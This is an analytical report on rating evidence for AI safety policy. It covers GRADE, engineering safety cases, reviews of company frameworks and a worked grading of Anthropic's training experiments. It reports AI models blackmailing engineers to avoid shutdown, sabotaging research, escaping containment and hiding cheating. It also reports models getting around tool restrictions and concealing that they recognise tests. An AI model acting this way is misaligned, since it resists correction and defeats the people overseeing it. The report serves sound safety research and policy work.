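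A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. That would bias the evidence in the opposite direction from the biases that worry Casper and colleagues.

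Their main objection is political. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the release of open models has to justify the ban to the people who would have used them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor justification. One could go further and say that someone can find a little evidence for almost any fear, so a government that acts on limited evidence has no principled place to stop.

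The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* adds that restrictions can backfire. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. The paper favors resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics whatever their cause.

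This is a good argument against basing burdensome laws on a number that nobody can justify, but a weaker one about which policy is safest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the direction of a policy's effects is uncertain, yet they also believe that most restrictions of this kind will make AI risks worse in the long run. They support that belief with reasoning and analogies, such as one to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and a panel would have to grade this evidence too.

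Some of the risks have also become less speculative. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) describes recent cases in which AI agents from leading companies escaped containment, launched cyberattacks on their own and hid their cheating. Researchers cannot derive the probability of extinction from these incidents, but they can study them as real failures of control.

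The two sides largely agree on process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies" and support transparency requirements, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. They want policymakers to tell researchers which kinds of evidence are most useful, which is part of what a grading system does. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive regulation, such as licenses for developers or bans on open models.

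### What a low grade permits

Casper and colleagues argue successfully against any rule that forbids action until the evidence reaches a certain grade. Their objection doesn't apply to GRADE, which separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can make a recommendation on low-certainty evidence, usually a conditional one but occasionally a strong one.

Suppose a panel considers two rules, one requiring developers to report serious incidents and one banning the release of model weights above some level of capability. Nobody has good evidence of how far either would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the panel rates its certainty as very low for both. It might still recommend incident reporting, which imposes little burden, is easy to repeal and is likely to produce better evidence. It might make no recommendation on the ban, which would heavily burden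 people who rely on open models. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that institutions should act on the best evidence they have, state what is uncertain and revise their controls as they learn more, but should not impose broad restrictions based on speculative claims alone.

Grading can also correct some of the skew. A panel chooses the outcomes that matter before it looks at the studies, so a harm that nobody has measured stays on the list and is shown as lacking evidence. Reviewers can lower a rating when they suspect selective reporting. But they cannot recover what a company never wrote down, so a grading system for AI would need disclosure rules like those Casper and colleagues propose.

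One remaining difficulty is that politicians may treat a low grade as a reason not to act, whatever the panel intended. "Very low certainty" describes the state of the research, but someone writing to a governor could easily restate it as "little scientific evidence of harm". The panel would at least have to publish each grade with its recommendation and the reasons for acting or waiting.

GRADE also does not settle who bears the burden of proof. After a few inconclusive tests, a panel could have very low certainty both that a model is dangerous and that it is safe. The company could then release the model if critics must prove danger, but would have to hold it back or add protections if the company must prove safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the more cautious course in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would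 help novices develop biological weapons.

Companies have more freedom to make that choice than governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on speculative forecasts but accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. A panel could therefore reasonably advise companies to adopt a restriction that it would not yet advise a legislature to impose. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A large developer that wrote such a restriction into its framework would be legally bound by it, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

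## The case for safety engineering instead

GRADE does not assign the burden of proof, but in nuclear power, aviation and several other hazardous industries it falls on the company, which must show that its system is acceptably safe before operating it. Some people think these industries are a better model for AI than medicine is. For example, a former safety lead at OpenAI wants regulators to treat AI like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

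### Many patients or one system

A guideline panel asks whether an option does more good than harm across many similar patients. Nobody can predict which patients a drug like baricitinib will save, but a doctor can still rely on the average because there are many patients and one patient's bad reaction does not hurt the others.

Safety engineers ask whether a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Knowing that new types of aircraft are safe on average would do little to reassure passengers boarding one of them. Frontier models are more like aircraft than patients in this respect, because there are few of them, each differs from the last, and a bad enough failure could harm people who never used the model. The average record of past models could look excellent until one of them caused a disaster, as the space shuttle's record did before Challenger.

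### How a safety case works

Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The regulator sets a goal, and the company works out how to meet it and argues that it has. This approach is appealing for AI because detailed rules can lag behind a fast-changing technology.

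One of their examples is software that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main claim in the safety case would be that the software is acceptably safe for this use in a particular kind of intensive care unit. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, usually one for each hazard. One hazard is a sudden change in dose, because a sharp increase can disturb the heart's rhythm and a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse. The safety case therefore needs a claim that the software rarely recommends sudden changes.

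To test the claim, the developers compared the software's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same cases. They counted a dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as large. Clinicians had made large changes 3% of the time, but the software recommended them 35% of the time, so the claim was false. The developers then retrained the software with a penalty that grew as changes exceeded 0.75, and gave it information about how much the dose was changing. The share of large changes in its recommendations fell to 8%.

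The next step is to challenge the argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of challenge. Rebutting a claim means giving evidence that it is false, and undercutting it means casting doubt on whether the evidence supports it. A reviewer could rebut the claim about doses by pointing out that 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, or undercut it by objecting that past cases from some hospitals do not show how the software will behave in others. The developers would have to respond, perhaps by making a doctor approve every large change. Hawkins wants developers to look for such challenges at each step of the argument, while they can still change the design.

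A guideline panel studying the same drug would pool trials to find out whether patients who received it lived longer. The result would be useful, but it would not have revealed that the software tended to change the dose abruptly.

### From hazard to tolerable risk

A safety case depends on risk management, which international standards such as ISO 31000 describe as a series of steps. The organization decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies what could go wrong. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, compares the risk with its tolerance, and treats any risk that is too high. It then checks how much risk remains and keeps monitoring, since the system and its surroundings will change.

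Aviation's tolerance for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Engineers can't wait for enough crashes to measure such a low rate, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 1 in 1,000,000, which is why redundancy is so valuable. But the calculation is wrong if one flood can disable both pumps.

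When a risk is too high, engineers prefer to remove the hazard. If they cannot, they add protections, and they rely on warnings to users only as a last resort. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model that could help someone build a weapon. The model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further guardrails because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. Someone responsible for the risk must then accept it or spend more on reducing it.

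British regulation often uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For AI, this principle would also need an upper limit on risk, because a company could do everything reasonably practicable and still leave a risk that nobody should accept.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not most of the practice. Researchers working on frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights confirm only part of that. An AI safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data and methods, and stay in use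 until the developer retires the model.

### What the company frameworks leave out

Two reviews have compared company frameworks with this kind of risk management. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the harsher one, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who do not speak for the whole institute. They examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They thought a framework should try to answer four questions:

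- What is the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability?
- What is the chance that it fails to notice when a model has acquired one?
- What is the chance that it cannot provide adequate protection?
- How much risk remains after it has applied every available protection?

None of the five frameworks included a process for estimating these probabilities, and none gave a figure for the remaining risk the company would accept. The reviewers also found that companies treated test results as if they showed everything a model could do. For example, Google DeepMind wrote about the risks that models pose, but the reviewers would have written about the risks that the company *assesses* them to pose.

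The companies also tended to leave out risks they did not understand. Anthropic excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because it did not yet understand that capability well enough. Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could identify a causal pathway and simulate a scenario. Collman and colleagues contrast this with the petroleum industry, where investigators use accidents and near misses to find risks that nobody had formally recorded.

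The reviewers believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they suspect that companies don't publish estimates because honest ones would look reckless. Readers can reject both views and still accept that the numbers are missing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions reviewed, but their current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons still describe a dangerous ability in words.

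The other review, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), is more sympathetic to the companies. This memo from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative compares five frameworks with international standards, covering Microsoft instead of xAI. Three of its authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also scores company frameworks. The table summarizes its findings.

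| Step | What standards expect | What the frameworks did |
|---|---|---|
| Set a tolerance | Criteria based on likelihood and severity | Set capability thresholds, mostly in words and with little justification |
| Identify risks | A broad search that records the limits of knowledge | Mostly started from a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
| Estimate risks | Several methods, leading to a level of risk | Relied heavily on model evaluations, without explaining how results translate into risk |
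| Compare with the tolerance | A comparison before and after adding protections | Often tied results to clear decisions, but rarely made both comparisons |
| Treat the risk | A justified plan and a judgment about what risk remains | Listed many protections but gave few details of how to apply them |
| Monitor and improve | Regular checks that the whole process works | Promised updates, but not always checks of this kind |

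Ziosi and colleagues also found that company frameworks contain things the standards lack. Some companies run a quick test for early signs of danger and do a deeper assessment only if they find any. Some frameworks provide for outside testing, incident reporting, and protections designed for AI, such as releasing a model in stages. The standards are often abstract and mostly written for AI systems with a specific application, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. A company that replaced its framework with ISO 31000 would gain a better process but lose much of the content specific to frontier AI.

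### Calculating without failure rates

Critics of this approach object that engineers can calculate risks only because they understand their machines. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) gives the example of a power grid, where engineers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of generators, transformers and lines. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It can also produce errors that look like correct answers, and fail in new ways that no one anticipated.

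Another difficulty is that a safety case normally covers a defined environment and intended use. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers usually set aside contrived situations and deliberate misuse. A general-purpose model has no single environment, and deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers. Attackers search for the one request that works, so failures are not random. They are also not independent, because a trick that fools a model may also fool a second copy monitoring it. Multiplying the two failure rates would then make the risk look far too small.

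Some engineers respond by adapting the calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method, described by Jackson and colleagues, in which assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, its access and where it could do harm. They trace how each could lead to damage, then place the risk in a broad band and write down their assumptions. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it does not supply the missing data. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of extinction also applies to these bands when the harm is unprecedented. Collman and colleagues would still want a number, even a guess, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2% chance, but a guess helps with those decisions only if it is accurate enough to distinguish the two.

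A better reply is that much of safety engineering doesn't need a failure rate, because engineers can limit what an unpredictable component can do. Habli and colleagues describe a drone whose AI component might suddenly order a large change of direction. A simple monitor can block such orders, and engineers can check the monitor without understanding the neural network. The same approach would work for the sepsis software, since a dose is a number and a hospital can cap how fast it changes. It works less well for a chatbot, because there is no simple test for whether a paragraph on virology is dangerous. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers can adapt methods from system safety, even though nobody can quantify AI's new kinds of failure the way engineers quantify failures in control systems.

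Safety engineers can also argue that failing to make the case is itself a finding, and a reason not to proceed. OpenAI accepted part of this in September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes the rigor of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Requiring that rigor would therefore stop some of OpenAI's current work, but requiring less would mean accepting arguments that no nuclear regulator would accept.

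### When developers argue for their own product

The company that wants to sell a system usually writes its safety case, so the document can easily turn into advocacy. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The document contained many errors and missed the main dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. Hawkins calls the underlying problem confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

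The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises the same concern in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a blog post that collects expert opinions. He thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgment by putting them in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, and he would rather they collected evidence of risk. Joshua Clymer, who has written about how to construct AI safety cases, replies that the exercise improved his own thinking by making him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once millions of people use a model. But he also thinks companies should publish risk reports for now, because they are less work and don't require the writer to convince everyone that the system is safe. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a step in that direction.

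Hawkins proposes building challenges into the process and then having independent reviewers examine the result. This should help if the reviewers have enough expertise and access to find the weak points. They also need enough power to delay a release, as WHO's committee could delay a guideline, because reviewers whom the company can ignore would add little.

Even supporters of safety cases admit that the evidence for their value is poor. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explained that few safety cases are public, and that no company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Evidence from hospitals that borrowed from other industries is also thin. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (2026) examined patient safety programs in several high-income countries. Only the Dutch program was explicitly based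 on the kind of safety management system that hazardous industries use, and it showed some improvement over time. These weaknesses don't favor guideline methods, since the study of WHO's reforms did not measure patients' health either.

### Grading the evidence in a safety case

Medicine already uses both guidelines and safety cases. Standards in England's health service require safety cases for health software, as *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains. A hospital can therefore follow a guideline on which drug to give for sepsis and require a safety case for the software that recommends the dose.

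AI companies and regulators could divide the work in a similar way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggests that a company could use each system's safety case to show how it has followed its framework. Whether a type of safeguard usually reduces misuse is a question about average effects, so a guideline panel could review the evidence and recommend what frameworks should require. Each developer would then have to show that the safeguard works on its own model.

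A panel could also help set the risk tolerance, which engineering alone cannot settle. How much risk of an epidemic people should accept in return for faster medical research depends on what they value and who bears the risk. At present, the companies mostly decide. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British House of Commons committee put "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of gaps in AI regulation.

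A safety case could include GRADE-style ratings of its evidence. Hawkins separates the argument about risk from what he calls confidence arguments, which explain why readers should trust a particular piece of evidence. The ratings could go in the confidence arguments. Reviewers might lower the rating of the sepsis software's 8% figure, for instance, because it came from past cases and not live use. A company that claimed its model could not help novices make a weapon would have to put a rating beside the trial that supports the claim.

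Rating each piece of evidence would not rate the whole argument, however. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) call for an explicit process for judging how a remaining doubt affects the rest of the argument and what harm could follow. Calculating a single confidence score may not be a reliable way to do this. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report, found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results. Proponents of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing whether the technique worked.

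A more modest rule would cap the conclusion's rating at that of the weakest claim it depends on. A safety case with nine well-tested claims and one guess would then get the rating of the guess, and the company would have a good reason to test the guess next.

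## Grading the evidence behind one safety rule

Reviewers can cap an argument at the rating of its weakest claim only if they can rate individual claims. They can use GRADE to do that for medical treatments, but GRADE relies on long experience of clinical trials, and nobody has comparable experience of experiments on AI models. This section applies GRADE to one rule, "train models on the reasons for good behavior, not on cases resembling the test", to show where the method is hard to apply. No guideline panel appears to have rated this rule, so the rating below is this report's own illustration.

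### From study design to a grade

Guidance on GRADE accumulated over 20 years in many separate papers, and Guyatt (2025) describes it as out of date and poorly organized in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. The *BMJ* therefore published a seven-part series, Core GRADE, which sets out the essentials. Reviewers first write the usual four-part question (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). They then choose what they want to be certain about (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 2*). For example, a panel might ask whether a drug has any effect, or whether the effect is large enough for patients to care, and the same trials can support a firmer answer to the first question than to the second.

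The type of study sets the starting level of certainty. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomized trials at high certainty and all other studies of treatments at low. The other studies start lower because patients who receive a drug in ordinary practice differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustment rarely removes every difference. A study with no comparison group nearly always falls further, to very low.

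One exception matters for AI. Reviewers don't need a comparison group to know what caused a harm if that harm almost never happens without the treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. These events rarely occur spontaneously in any 30-day period, so the study counts as high-certainty evidence.

After setting the starting level, reviewers consider five reasons to lower it.

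| Reason | When it applies | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies could have distorted the result | Doctors who know which heart failure patients got a new drug may treat the two groups differently |
| Inconsistency | Results differ widely, and no explanation proposed in advance accounts for it | Some trials of a drug find a large benefit and others find none |
| Indirectness | The studies tested something other than what the decision is about | Trials of two heart valve procedures measured the size of the valve opening, not patients' long-term symptoms |
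| Imprecision | There are too few data to tell whether the effect matters | In one trial of nortriptyline for smokers, the quit rate could have been 16% lower or 87% higher with the drug |
| Publication bias | Unfavorable studies may be missing | All the evidence comes from small studies that industry paid for |

Each reason can lower the rating by one level, or by two if the problem is severe. Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted studies that were not randomized. Core GRADE allows this when the effect is large or grows with the dose. Older guidance also allows it when the likely remaining flaws would have made a real effect look smaller than it is. This third ground still appears in recent work such as *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, written for Italian pediatric societies.

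Reviewers rate each outcome separately, as they did for baricitinib, and match their wording to the grade. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably" reduces it when certainty is moderate and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that the effects are very uncertain.

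Under GRADE's Evidence-to-Decision criteria, a panel weighs the certainty of the evidence along with how serious the problem is, how large the benefits and harms are, how people value them, what the option costs, whether it is fair, and whether people would accept it and could carry it out. In the last article of the series, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) want panels to state the values behind each recommendation and generally to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

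### What Anthropic's researchers did

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The setting was fictional, but the behavior was bad enough that Anthropic changed its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind those changes. The experiments mainly measured how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of them used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

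The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. This barely reduced the misbehavior rate. They then had Claude write its responses under an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in the new transcripts but reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on them reduced the misbehavior rate much further.

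The third dataset was quite different because the user has the ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without a person's approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the choice of a number to the people responsible.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior in the three dilemmas |
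|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, showing good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with reasoning about values | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

In a broader automated audit the researchers also ran, the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behavior. Plain training on cases like the test did not improve results on audits of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, fits this pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test, and it almost never blackmails anyone in that test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaves much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

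In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents instead of conversations. They used synthetic articles about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller type of model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

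The rule combines two claims, that training should teach reasons and that it should avoid cases like the test. Teaching reasons seems to help, because adding them to cases like the test cut misbehavior from 15% to about 3%. The second claim has less support. With reasons and enough data, training on cases like the test produced test results as good as the advice conversations did, and the advice conversations did better only on the audit. Using conversations unlike the test was also not enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misbehavior was 19%, close to the starting rate.

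### Evidence from other teams

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments at another company. The closest test is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's results. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions, a second on the same number about AIs choosing bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, without the kind of safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

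On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies finished in the expected order. On most conversational tests, the copy trained on good examples did about as well as the copy trained on bad ones. It did better on the blackmail test but worse on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On tests that required the models to carry out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that documents about either good or bad AIs might make alignment more prominent to a model, which could then learn good behavior faster.

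This is a reason for caution about documents and stories, but not a failed replication. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an outside dataset, with no constitution or advice conversations. OpenAI also did only one training run per condition.

A more direct reason for doubt comes from Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that some training generalizes much worse than other training. But the constitution documents are meant to shape character, so Lindsey's comment bears on the favored method as well as the rejected one.

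*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging. In this study, AI agents looked for training methods to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that some fixes carry over to new settings. But the work came from an Anthropic fellowship program, and the new settings were still tests.

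### Rating the rule

A panel would first have to define the question. The population is current AI models working as agents, and the intervention is training that explains why some actions are better than others. The comparator is training on cases that resemble the test and show good behavior without dwelling on the reasons. The outcome people care about is harmful action in real use. In the three dilemmas, models misbehaved in 15% of cases with the comparator and about 3% with the intervention. Per 1,000 cases, that is 150 compared with about 30, or about 120 fewer with the intervention.

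It seems fair to start the rating at high, even though Kutasov and colleagues did not randomize anything. Evidence without randomization normally starts at low. But medicine randomizes patients because they differ from one another, and these experiments began with copies of the same model, so no hidden difference between the copies could explain the result.

Risk of bias then lowers the grade by one level. The researchers tried many versions of their datasets and describe this as one of the most important parts of the work. They also compared several added instructions, and the 3% is the result for the best one. When someone picks the best of many options on one test, part of its lead is usually luck, and the lead tends to shrink on a new test. The researchers did guard against differences in dataset size by repeating some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, and the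 results were similar.

Evidence does not lose a level just because a developer tested its own models, since Core GRADE's list of biases in trials does not include who paid. Funding matters elsewhere, because companies can leave bad results unpublished or compare a new product with a weak rival. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In 7 of 49 trials, researchers began enrolling patients after an earlier trial had shown a better treatment than the one the control group would get. Industry was the main funder of all seven.

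Publication bias is also possible, since outsiders cannot know what else Anthropic tried. OpenAI's negative results show that companies sometimes publish disappointing findings, but that is only one example. The possible bias does not lower the rating another level because it overlaps with the concern about picking the best result. Guyatt and colleagues likewise warn reviewers not to count one flaw twice.

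The comparator is more questionable, because showing good behavior without reasons is a weak version of training on cases like the test. The strong version matched the advice data in the three dilemmas, so a panel that used it as the comparator would find almost no difference there.

Inconsistency depends on how broadly the panel defines the intervention. If the intervention includes any training on stories and documents about good AIs, OpenAI's results conflict with Anthropic's and the rating should fall. If it includes only training that explains reasons, there is just one set of experiments, with no other results to compare. Lindsey's comment resembles a doctor's account of experience with patients, which GRADE considers but rates as very low certainty evidence.

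Imprecision is hard to judge because running a test many times gives a precise figure for one trained model but does not show how much that figure would change if the researchers trained the model again. The gap between 15% and 3% is wide enough that the evidence keeps its current level here, but a real panel should still ask for repeated training runs.

Indirectness is the largest problem, and how much it costs depends on the outcome.

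| Outcome | Start | Risk of bias | Indirectness | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior by Claude Sonnet 4 in the three dilemmas | High | −1 | 0 | Moderate |
| Misbehavior by Claude Sonnet 4 in general, inferred from the audit | High | −1 | −1 | Low |
| Harmful actions by current models in real use | High | −1 | −2 | Very low |

In GRADE's wording, training on reasons probably reduces misbehavior in the three dilemmas and may reduce that model's misbehavior in general. Its effect on how current models behave in real use is very uncertain.

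Another panel could reasonably start at low because the experiments were not randomized. It would struggle to justify rating up for the fivefold reduction or the further improvement with more data, because GRADE allows this only for rigorous studies and the panel would already have marked these down for bias. It would therefore rate even the first outcome as very low. The two panels would agree about real use but differ by two levels on the fictional dilemmas, just because they disagreed about what kind of study this is.

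### Why the last row loses two levels

The fictional dilemmas are a surrogate for real harm, and surrogates are the kind of indirectness most likely to lower a rating. Guyatt and colleagues use an example from kidney failure to explain whether to lower the rating by one level or two. Patients care about fractures, but trials may instead measure calcium and phosphate in the blood, or bone density. The blood measurements predict fractures poorly, so relying on them lowers the rating by two levels. Bone density predicts fractures better and may lower it by only one.

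Nobody knows which of these a fictional blackmail scenario resembles. Real misbehavior so far has looked rather different from that scenario. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Training that stops blackmail in a story might also stop a model from working around an access restriction, but the experiments did not test this.

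Incidents like these could supply better evidence. A panel does not need a comparison group to know that Claude submitted the form, just as it does not need one to identify complications of a colonoscopy. If the panel also knew how many comparable tasks Claude had completed without trouble, it could be fairly certain of the rate of such incidents. Comparisons of the rates for models with different training would be less certain, because newer models also differ in ability and do different work.

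The other gap is between models. In medicine, differences in population rarely lower the evidence rating by a level, because long experience shows that treatments usually have similar relative effects in different groups of patients. AI researchers have no such experience with successive models. Sonnet 4 was already old when Kutasov and colleagues published, and by December 2026 Anthropic had reached Claude Mythos 5.2. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every released model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at larger scales.

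Medical guideline panels have faced this problem with a fast-changing virus. In 2020 and 2021, randomized trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant emerged with changes to the protein that the drugs attach to. Nobody had tested the drugs against omicron in trials, but laboratory tests showed that they neutralized it much less well. The WHO panel decided that the earlier trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. Good evidence about an AI model could likewise be nearly irrelevant to its successor, and a quick laboratory test might be the first sign.

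### Are AI models like laboratory animals?

*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence from preclinical animal studies* (Hooijmans et al., 2018) adapts GRADE to experiments in which animals stand in for people. A well-run experiment can give high certainty about mice, but reviewers must separately judge how well the result applies to people. The table above similarly gives one rating for Sonnet 4 in the dilemmas and a lower one for current models in real use.

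In some ways AI models are better subjects than mice. Researchers can start every experiment with identical copies, undo a treatment completely and repeat a test as often as they can afford. They can also test the model they plan to release, whereas a drug company has to extrapolate from one species to another. A panel could therefore remove much of the gap between populations by asking for the experiments to be repeated on each new model, at least where the developer can afford the training.

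The comparison with mice fails when a language model works out that it is being tested, because it might then behave better, which a mouse would not. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the researcher Neel Nanda, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's score of 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment looked very good until researchers found that it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic had also trained this model on scenarios resembling its test, which may have partly taught it what a test looks like.

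A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. When they used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. The problem may be growing, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

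The GRADE category for this problem depends on which models recognize the test. If every model in an experiment recognizes it equally often, the problem is indirectness, because the results describe behavior under observation and the decision is about behavior in real use. If the training makes a model better at recognizing tests, the problem is bias, because the trained model would look safer than the untrained one even if both behaved the same in real use. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own kind of training but did not control for it.

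Kutasov and colleagues can rule out one version of the problem. Their base models finished initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it. The models could still have recognized the story as contrived, and a model trained on thousands of conversations about ethical dilemmas might do so especially quickly.

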